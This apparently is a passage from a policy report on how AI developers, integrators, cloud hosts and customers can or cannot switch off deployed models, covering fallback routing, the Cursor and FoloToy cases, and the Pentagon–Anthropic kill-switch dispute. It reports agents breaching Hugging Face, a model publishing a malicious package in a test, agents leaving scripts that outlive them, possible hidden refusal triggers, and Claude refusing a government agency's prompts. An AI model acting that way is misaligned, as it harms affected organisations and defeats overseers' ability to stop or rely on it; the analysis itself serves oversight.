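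OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, and said that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Cursor could have chosen an earlier end date. OpenAI delayed the cutoff to give the programmers who relied on its models time to adjust, not because of any technical limit on how fast a server can refuse a key.

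After the cut-off, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering keys from their own OpenAI accounts and paying OpenAI directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), those keys would have worked for Cursor's chat and agent features but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. OpenAI would have stopped supplying Cursor but continued to serve many of the same people inside the program. It would also have been able to see more about each programmer's use, because each would have had their own account, which OpenAI could suspend separately.

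On 12 November, OpenAI extended the arrangement instead of cutting off access, and it named no new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. It now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had been especially reluctant to let SpaceX use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the agreement strengthens protections around how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used. The companies have given no details of those protections.

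OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind beyond mentioning technical progress by the two teams. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular product while trying to increase its revenue before a stock-market listing. This is unconfirmed, but it would fit a problem O'Brien and colleagues identified in 2023, when they listed potential harm to the AI company among the disincentives to using deployment corrections. A developer that cuts off an integrator loses the revenue from everyone who uses the integrator's product.

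## What continues and what breaks after access is cut

When a developer refuses a product's requests, the model stops working for that product but the integrator's software keeps running. That software may send the same work to another company's model within seconds. Even without a second model, it can go on acting on answers it received before the cut-off.

### How a product switches to another model

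An integrator can place a routing layer between its wrapper and its suppliers, which is a program that chooses which model receives each request. For the claims tool, the routing layer would hold a key for each supplier and an ordered list of models, and send each request to the first model on the list. If it gets an error, or no reply within a set time, it may try again once or twice before sending the same text to the fallback model. After several failures in a row, it can send everything to the fallback model and test the original one every few minutes. A clerk might notice only a short delay on one claim.

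The routing layer often can't tell why a request failed. A revoked key typically produces error code 401, which means that the server did not accept the credential, but a technical fault can produce the same code. Runbear's *Elevated errors for OpenAI Assistants-based agents* (2026), a status notice from a company whose agents rely on OpenAI, describes intermittent 401 errors caused by a fault at OpenAI in April 2026. Runbear told customers not to change their keys, and OpenAI marked the fault as resolved about eleven and a half hours after Runbear's first notice. An integrator that wants its product to keep working during such a fault will set the routing layer to switch models on a 401, and the same setting will switch models when a developer deliberately cuts off access.

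Integrators can also switch models by hand. In *My OpenAI assistants aren't working with the API! HELP!*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one integrator describes moving all its clients' bots to GPT-4.1 mini after GPT-4o mini stopped working. Both are OpenAI models, so the switch would not have helped if OpenAI had suspended the integrator's account. An integrator that wants protection against a suspension needs a second supplier.

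Whether fallback defeats the purpose of a cut-off depends on what the developer wanted to stop. If the model itself is the danger, as the US government believed of Fable 5, switching to a model without the same weakness is a good result. But if an insurer is using the claims tool to write unfair rejection letters, the fallback model will probably write them too.

### The advice to keep a second supplier

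The advisory company Gartner warns in *First Take*, its response to the AI Kill Switch Act, that a product written for a single supplier's API will break at once if the government orders that supplier's model offline. It recommends that buyers route requests through a proxy they control, which can switch to another model or fall back to an open-source model on their own servers. Gartner also expects clients and business insurers to ask whether a company could stop a supplier's model that had gone wrong. A proxy would help there too, because it can also block requests.

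Recent experience supports the advice. Kilo (2026), a blog post from a company whose coding tool lets programmers switch models, says that Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025 with less than five days' notice. Windsurf, also a coding tool, then offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate to keep its users. The post also claims that Cursor survived OpenAI's cut-off because it had its own model, Composer 2.5, built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. That claim was premature, because OpenAI never carried out the cut-off, but the model may still have put Cursor in a stronger position.

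A second supplier is a sensible precaution for an insurer, because people waiting for a car repair should not have to wait longer over a dispute between two technology companies. Having a backup could also make a developer more willing to revoke the integrator's key, since doing so would cause less harm to the other 199 insurers.

However, the same fallback would serve the insurer the developer was trying to stop. To stop that insurer's letters, the developer would need the integrator's help or similar action from every other supplier. If the fallback is an open-weight model on the integrator's own servers, there is no other supplier to ask.

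Developers could reduce this conflict by returning a separate error code for suspensions over misuse. An integrator could then set its routing layer to switch models during a fault but stop and alert staff after a suspension. This would help only if the integrator wanted to cooperate.

### What FoloToy and Delphi did after their suspensions

In November 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund's annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), described tests of four toys containing chatbots. The Singapore company FoloToy made one of them, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. According to The National (2025), the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and sometimes discussed sexual topics for more than ten minutes. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended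 FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy also stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit.

The bear was back on sale less than two weeks after the report came out. In a statement quoted in MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, FoloToy said it had spent a full week on review and testing and had improved its content filters and protections for children.

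It is uncertain which model the bear then used. The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025), an AFP report, found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the models customers could choose for the bear in FoloToy's web portal. He took this as a sign that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Months later, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1.

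Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have lied about the model or opened a new account under another name. Opening a new account would not have been hard. When PIRG tested the sign-up process at five developers, only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card number. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

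FoloToy could already use models from other suppliers before the suspension. PIRG had also tested the bear with a model from Mistral, and that version explained where to find knives, pills and matches and how to light the matches. Removing GPT-4o alone could not make the bear safe, because FoloToy still chose the replacement model and the filters around it.

In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the start-up Delphi, which had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI suspends startup that used GPT-4 model to impersonate presidential candidate* (2024) reports that the bot came from two entrepreneurs who had set up a political committee to support Phillips before the New Hampshire primary. OpenAI said in a statement carried in Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*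 that the account holder had knowingly broken its rules. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed the rules allowed the bot, according to NY1 (2024).

GZERO Media reported that Dean.Bot lasted only a few days. It is unclear whether the bot ran on another model before it disappeared, or what Delphi used for its other work. The primary was only days away, so there was probably little reason to rebuild the bot. FoloToy probably had more reason to keep its product working, because it had toys to sell before Christmas.

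### Work that continues without any model

Suppose the claims tool saves its decisions during the day, and a separate program then carries out 1,000 of them an hour, paying approved claims and posting rejection letters. If the developer cuts off access at 6 pm with 12,000 decisions waiting, the program can continue without the model because the model has already produced those decisions. It carries out the last one at 6 am, 12 hours after the cut-off.

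If the integrator pauses the program at 8 pm, it can have staff check the remaining 10,000 decisions. It could also hold back only one insurer's decisions, which would be about 60 of the original queue for an insurer with an average share of the work, and let the rest go out. The developer can do neither, because the queue is on the integrator's computers.

Requests still waiting for an answer at 6 pm may fail, go to a fallback model, or stay in a queue and retry. If they keep retrying and the developer restores access a week later, thousands of old requests could go through at once. Some would concern claims that clerks had since settled by hand, and the tool might pay those claims again.

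The model's earlier outputs also stay in the claims files. If it wrongly described a driver as having a history of fraud, a clerk or a fallback model may rely on that description months later. To correct this, the integrator needs a record of which model wrote which passage.

Agents that can write and run software may leave behind programs that keep running after the developer cuts off the model. For example, an insurer might ask an agent to tidy up old claims, and the agent might write a script that closes any claim with missing documents after 30 days and schedule it to run every night. The script would keep closing claims until someone at the insurer found and removed it.

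Credentials can outlast the model too. If the integrator gives an agent a key to an insurer's payment system, the key stays valid when the model stops. A fallback model could make payments with it, and so could anyone who found a copy in a script or log. The insurer would have to cancel the key to prevent this.

### Cleaning up in someone else's systems

An agent may also have acted on computers that neither the developer nor the integrator controls. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop its agents, but Hugging Face had to search its systems for anything the agents had changed, replace any credentials they might have seen, and decide when the systems were safe to use again.

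A model can also publish software that other people install. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a misconfigured test and that the package ran on 15 systems. Stopping Mythos 5 would not have removed those copies. The operator of the public index could take the package down, but the owners of the affected computers would have to remove their own copies.

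Stopping an agent earlier leaves less to clean up. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

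### Products that fail when access ends

Cutting off a model can itself cause harm if the product has no safe state, a condition in which it can wait without the model until people take over. The claims tool has a safe state if clerks can still open the files, work out an amount themselves and see which payments have gone out, but not if they can open claims only through the model. The tool may also fail unsafely if access ends after it pays a garage but before it records the payment, because a clerk might then pay the garage again.

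Many products had to cope with losing a service they used when OpenAI closed its Assistants API on 26 August 2026. Integrators had used this API to store an assistant's instructions, choice of model, list of tools and conversations on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI gave a year's warning in a forum announcement (OpenAI, 2025) and offered a replacement, the Responses API, which gave access to its current models.

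Some products broke anyway. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, an integrator describes losing its help bot. The files that the bot searched were intact, but the integrator could no longer retrieve the bot's instructions. A former colleague had written them on OpenAI's website years earlier, and nobody had kept a copy in the company's own code. The thread also describes users complaining within hours, and a team that knew the API was closing but did not know its own product used it. These are a few unverified accounts, so they don't show how many products failed.

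OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* says that integrators can no longer retrieve stored conversations through the API and must rely on their own copies. It also describes how to turn an assistant into a reusable "prompt" stored by OpenAI, but says that OpenAI is retiring those prompts too. An integrator that followed this route may have to move its instructions twice.

One forum user argued that OpenAI should have blocked the API a week before deleting the data. Integrators who had missed the warnings would then have noticed the failure in time to save their instructions. The same approach would make sense in an emergency, because a developer can refuse all of a product's requests at once and still let the integrator download its stored data.

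Downstream companies often did not know whether the closure affected them. In *Deprecation Notice*, a customer of the software company Zoho posted OpenAI's email on Zoho's help forum and asked what it meant for users of the integration. In *Clarification regarding "Custom Assistant" and OpenAI Deprecation (August 2026)*, eranmre2 (2026) asked the chat company AnyChat whether a feature with instructions written in AnyChat itself also depended on the old API. nocode.tech warned users of Make, a service for linking applications without programming, not to expect a direct replacement for its Assistants modules.

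OpenWidget, which supplies an AI assistant for customers' websites, planned a more orderly shutdown and gave customers time to prepare. It announced in *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) that it would switch off its integration on 25 August, a day before OpenAI closed the API, and told customers to export their chat histories from OpenAI. Customers would lose the assistant, but OpenWidget said the rest of its product would keep working.

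An emergency cut-off would leave much less time to prepare. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, but allows less when safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. However, replacing a model can be easier than replacing an API. An integrator may only need to change the model's name and test the results, whereas the closure of the Assistants API forced some integrators to rebuild part of their software.

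### Off switches held by the product's operator

The company that operates a product can stop parts of it that the developer cannot reach. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a tool from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The tool then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop order stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it.

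In the claims example, the integrator operates the tool. The table shows what happens if the developer only refuses the integrator's requests, compared with what the integrator's own off switch could do.

| What remains | After the developer's access cut-off | With the integrator's off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to another supplier's model | Continue | Stop, if the switch covers the routing layer |
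| 12,000 queued decisions | Go out over 12 hours | Integrator can hold all of them or one insurer's |
| A script an agent scheduled on an insurer's computers | Keeps running | Keeps running until the insurer removes it |
| A key to an insurer's payment system | Stays valid | Integrator can block its use in the tool, and the insurer can cancel it |
| Software an agent installed on a stranger's computer | Stays there | Stays there |
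| The same model in other companies' products | Keeps running | Keeps running |

The developer can handle the case in the last row by withdrawing the model from everyone, which no integrator can do. But the integrator can be more selective within its own product, and it can return unfinished claims to clerks.

The integrator has to stop things in the right order. If it blocks the original model first, the routing layer may start sending work to the fallback model before anyone turns the fallback off. It should instead pause payments and letters, disable the routing layer and block the agents' credentials, and then check for scheduled scripts. The shutdown switch should also run on a separate system with its own credentials, so that an agent with access to the claims tool cannot disable it.

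The integrator must also be willing to use the switch and leave the product off. FoloToy voluntarily stopped selling its bear, but after a week of its own tests, it decided the bear was safe enough to sell again.

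## Models hosted by cloud companies and government contractors

Many companies and government agencies get a model from the cloud company that already runs their other software. If the cloud company also runs the model, the developer has to ask it to refuse a request or revoke a key, and cannot do either itself.

### How a model gets into a cloud company's accounts

According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team keeps a separate account for each model developer in every region where the service operates. An account here is a closed-off part of AWS's computers with its own access rules. The developer delivers its model to AWS, and Bedrock copies the software into the account. The Bedrock team owns and operates the account, and the developer can't get into it, so the developer can't see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

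Customers can switch off their own use of a model. According to AWS's documentation on model access, when someone first calls a model from AWS's marketplace, Bedrock tries to enable it for that customer's whole account, and everybody in the account can then use it. In GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for US government work, the customer must first request the model and accept a licence. AWS re:Post's *Configuring Bedrock foundation model access in GovCloud* notes that the customer can later remove its access to most models. For the exceptions, such as Amazon's own Nova models, the customer can block calls with an access rule.

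Suppose the integrator moves the claims tool to Bedrock. The table shows who could then do what.

| Action | Developer | AWS | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tool's requests | No | In limited circumstances | Yes |
| Refuse the tool's requests | Only by asking AWS | Yes | Yes, by removing its own access |
| Withdraw the model from every Bedrock customer | Only by asking AWS | Yes | No |
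| Put a new version on Bedrock | Supplies it | Installs it | No |
| Decide what a new version will refuse to do | Yes | No | No |

A cloud company can also handle the orders and billing for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer then has the same controls over those customers as over its direct ones. Anthropic sells Claude through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as Bedrock, but a customer can't tell from the name on the invoice whose machines run the model. To find out who could switch off its product, a customer has to ask each cloud company who operates the account that holds the weights.

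### Enforcing a usage policy through the host

A developer that can't reach the running copy can still turn to its contracts. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and a suspension clause lets a supplier stop serving a customer that breaks the policy. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer must learn of the breach, identify the customer responsible, and persuade the host to act.

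Without the logs, a developer will find it hard to learn of the breach. The host can help, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS may run automated checks for breaches of developers' policies as well as its own. But AWS designed Bedrock to keep its own staff away from customer data too, with exceptions for particular models. It stores or reviews prompts and answers only in limited circumstances. An automated check might detect a request for malware, but it would probably miss an insurer's unfair rejection letters.

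The developer may also have no contract with the company that breaks its policy. In the claims example, the integrator accepts the model's licence, and the 200 insurers sign contracts only with the integrator. If the integrator copied the developer's policy into those contracts, it would be up to the integrator to enforce it. The developer could ask AWS to suspend the integrator, but that would stop the tool at all 200 insurers, even if only one had broken the policy.

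A host can withdraw a model quickly if it agrees to do so. AWS announced Fable 5's withdrawal about four hours after the government's order reached Anthropic. At 50 requests a second, the claims tool would send 720,000 requests in that time, about 3,600 of them from an insurer with an average share of the traffic. But AWS had little reason to resist after a government order. If a developer asked AWS to cut off a paying customer over a disputed breach, complying would lose AWS revenue and might break its own contract with that customer. The developer could sue or refuse to supply new models, but the existing copy would keep running in the meantime.

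Government contractors have even less reason than cloud companies to help a developer shut down a model. A contractor that runs a model for an agency depends on that agency for its income, and the agency may be using the model for secret work that neither of them is free to discuss with the developer. The US military's dispute with Anthropic brought this arrangement before two courts, so it is the best-documented case of a developer that could not switch off its own model.

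### The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic would disable Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. It reaches these models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, which agreed to a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

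In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Department's terms. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth announced the designation the next day and made it formal on 3 March.

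The Department's reasons come mostly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. He also warned that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, which he called "drift", and that a model whose workings the Department could not inspect might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

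Two incidents made the Department more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation while talking to one of the Department's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

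The phone call would have given Anthropic a say in an operation only if the Department felt bound by the contract. A commander who ignored the policy could have kept using Claude, and Anthropic might never have found out. Disabling the model would have required a technical route into the Department's systems, and the memo did not describe one.

### Anthropic's sworn reply and the district court's findings

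Anthropic sued in two courts. In the California case, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic only provides the model to the Department or its main contractor and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it after deployment. It can't read the Department's prompts either.

Ramasamy also answered the claim about drift, saying that a deployed Claude model is static and can't get worse on its own. Anthropic can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one to replace it. Before the new model can go into operational use, the cloud provider and the Department test its security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the Department decides when to install a new version.

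On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because she found that the important facts were not in dispute. She wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" to Claude once it is running in a national security system. She noted that the government had backed away from the main part of its risk assessment, which had relied on Anthropic having a backdoor.

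Lin called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a prompt or change what the model does.

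The sworn declaration that Anthropic could not interfere is convincing because the Department was well placed to disprove it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, so the declaration alone would be weak evidence. But the Department and its contractors ran the systems, and the Department had said it was checking Anthropic's technology for malicious software. It did not claim to have found any, and it offered no evidence that its tests would miss a weakness that Anthropic had planted. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

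The remaining argument was that the Department could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. She also noted that Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

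### The appeals court and the next version of Claude

Four weeks later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation of Anthropic under another law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2-1 majority that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

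One of those refusals was probably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, where the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The government raised this episode repeatedly in California. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The episode shows that a developer's safeguards can stop a government agency's work without anyone at the company deciding to stop it, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer.

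By the time the appeals court ruled, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas already telling the lawyers at the hearing in May to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Department would still be worried that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

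Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, indicates that she disagreed about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She had also sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

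### Why the two courts disagreed

The two courts largely agreed about what Anthropic could do to a running copy of Claude. Their rulings differed mostly because they applied different laws with different wording.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers military procurement | Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
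| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic's conduct qualify? | No, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic stated its limits openly | Yes, because training Claude to refuse tasks changes how it functions |
| Constitutional claims | Anthropic won on free speech and due process | Anthropic lost on both |

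Anthropic argued to the D.C. Circuit that "manipulate" should mean something sinister because it ends a list that includes sabotage. The majority disagreed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. RedState reports that Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority said its ruling didn't conflict with the California one because the word "adversary" implies hostility and "any person" doesn't.

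The courts disagreed about the Department's motives. Lin thought the government had made an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington thought it had excluded a supplier for refusing an essential contract term. Their dispute was over how to interpret the events of February and March, and different statutory wording would not have settled it.

The court upheld the designation even though Anthropic proved that it had no kill switch. The majority's reading of "manipulate" seems very broad. Developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so by the same reasoning almost any developer could count as a supply chain risk if its model refused a task the Department wanted done. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise warns that the government could now use the 2018 law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with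 its aims.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order of 26 March, which temporarily blocked the designation, but both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The October article in National Law Review reported no further action in California since Lin's final ruling.

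### What a developer can control through new versions

The appeals court was right that Anthropic influences Claude Gov through the models it trains, but this gives Anthropic much less control than an off switch would. To stop the Department from using Claude for a particular kind of operation, Anthropic would have to train a model that refused such work and deliver it to the host. The model would then have to pass the Department's tests, and the Department would have to choose to install it. Until then, the old version would keep working. If the new version refused realistic tasks during testing, evaluators could reject it and keep the old one.

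A developer acting in bad faith might hide the refusal. Evaluators can try only a sample of possible prompts, so a model that refused only in rare circumstances could pass. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, and her point is strongest here, because nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do. However, Anthropic couldn't trigger a hidden refusal whenever it liked. It would have to predict, months in advance, which prompts to make the model refuse. If it trained the model to respond to a secret signal instead, it would need someone to get that signal into a classified system to which Anthropic can't send messages.

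Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, has a reasonable point about planning. A military that builds its work around Claude has to consider what the next version will refuse to do, even if the current one works perfectly. That is a reason to test new versions carefully and keep a second supplier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could interrupt an operation already under way.

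A developer can also stop supplying new versions. This takes effect slowly because the customer still has a working model, but the disadvantage to the customer grows as rival models improve. It would probably matter most to a customer that needs the latest model to keep up with an opponent, as a military might. An insurer whose claims tool already works might not notice the loss for a long time.

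### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

The Department could remove Claude without Anthropic's help, because the Department and its contractors controlled the systems. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch if it wanted another supplier. In early March, the Department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The order also covered contractors' work for the Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the deadline as "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at the latest.

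Other agencies moved much faster. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Department of War and some others six months. The Office of Personnel Management announced the same day that it had blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered Anthropic's tools blocked at the firewall. An agency can block a chatbot with one change to a network or an account, and its staff can go back to working without it.

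The Department of War had more to replace because its contractors had built Claude into products they supplied to it. Trade associations told the California court that some of their members would have to re-engineer those products to keep their contracts. An integrator that switches models has to rewrite its instructions and recheck the results, because two models can answer the same prompt differently. A replacement for classified work would also have to go through the security tests and evaluations that each new Claude model had faced. Vetting a supplier can take even longer, and Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance had taken 18 months. Vetting would not necessarily have delayed every replacement, since Hegseth said in February that the Department had many other suppliers to choose from, and some may already have had clearance.

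The Department also wanted Claude to keep working during the change. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was not helpful. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that this continued use contradicted the ban on other contractors using Claude. The continued use is also hard to reconcile with Michael's memo. If officials had really expected Anthropic to disable Claude during an operation, relying on it for six more months would have been a strange risk, especially after publicly insulting the company.

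Litigation complicated the removal. Lin's order of 26 March blocked the designation under Section 3252, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the one under the 2018 law. The judges gave more weight to the military's need to manage its own AI supply during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit's final ruling. In October, National Law Review was still advising contractors to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, which suggests that many had not finished removing it.

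Indirect uses are hard to define as well as to find. A contractor may have used Claude to write part of a program that now runs without any model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. They added that the Department could still forbid this by other means. Even if it did, code that Claude had already written would keep running until someone replaced it.

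## Models running on hardware the customer controls

A customer that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it after the developer and every cloud company have withdrawn it. The developer can still disable some of these copies, because certain phones and browsers install its updates and certain servers need its permission to keep running the model. A computer running downloaded open weights usually needs neither updates nor permission from the developer.

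### Models on phones and in browsers

Google's Chrome browser downloads a model called Gemini Nano onto computers powerful enough to run it. Websites and the browser's own features can then use the model to summarise or rewrite text without sending that text to Google. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time the browser starts. Chrome keeps using the old version while it downloads the new one, then switches without interrupting the user.

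Google makes both the model and the browser, so it can replace a faulty version of Gemini Nano without help from the websites that use it. However, an offline computer keeps the old version, and so does a browser that its owner leaves open for two weeks. Chrome also deletes the model, possibly in the middle of a task, if the disk is nearly full, if a company's administrator disables the feature, or if the user has not met the requirements for 30 days. Google's list of reasons for deletion does not include an order from Google, but the company could probably remove the model by updating Chrome.

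Digital Trends' *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation with important answers* (2026) reports that users themselves can remove the model, which takes up about 4 GB, and disable everything that depends on it through a setting in Chrome. Deleting the files by hand doesn't work for long, because Chrome can download them again. According to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, some Chrome AI features that never used the local model may keep running after it is removed.

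Apple has stopped one use of a model on people's phones through a software update. In December 2024, one of its notification summaries misrepresented a BBC headline, so users read that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) understood that a small Apple model wrote these summaries on the device. In January 2025, Apple's iOS 18.3 update switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps (Pickr, *Apple's iOS 18.3 rolls out with less intelligence on news summaries*). Summaries for other apps still worked, according to Silicon Republic. Apple had changed the software around the model and left the model in place. Phones without the update would presumably have gone on summarising the news.

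An update also works only if the device accepts it. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal briefing for businesses, notes that switching off a local device requires some form of remote access, and that the user may have modified the device to prevent it.

### Licensed models on a customer's own servers

A bank or a ministry may want to run a large model in its own building so that its data never leaves. Google sells Gemini this way through Google Distributed Cloud. When Google was preparing to offer Gemini 2.5 Pro on customers' premises, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called it the first proprietary frontier model available there. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not support on-premises use of their latest models.

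Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes a connected version and an air-gapped one. In the connected version, Google manages hardware at the customer's site and links it to Google's cloud. Google could probably withdraw a model from that hardware much as it would from its own data centre, unless the customer disconnected it first. The air-gapped version has no connection to Google and runs entirely inside the customer's perimeter. Google can stop supplying new versions, but it cannot reach the copy already installed. Anthropic was in the same position with the Pentagon's classified copies of Claude.

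The computing company Cirrascale offers Gemini on a server that Google does not own. diyhaven858's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a reposted press report, quotes Cirrascale's Driggers as saying that the arrangement is "completely outside of Google". The report also describes the model as vanishing when someone pulls the plug. This feature protects the weights if someone steals the server, but the server is in the customer's building, where Google can't unplug it. Google could use the feature to stop the model only if the server needed something from Google to start again.

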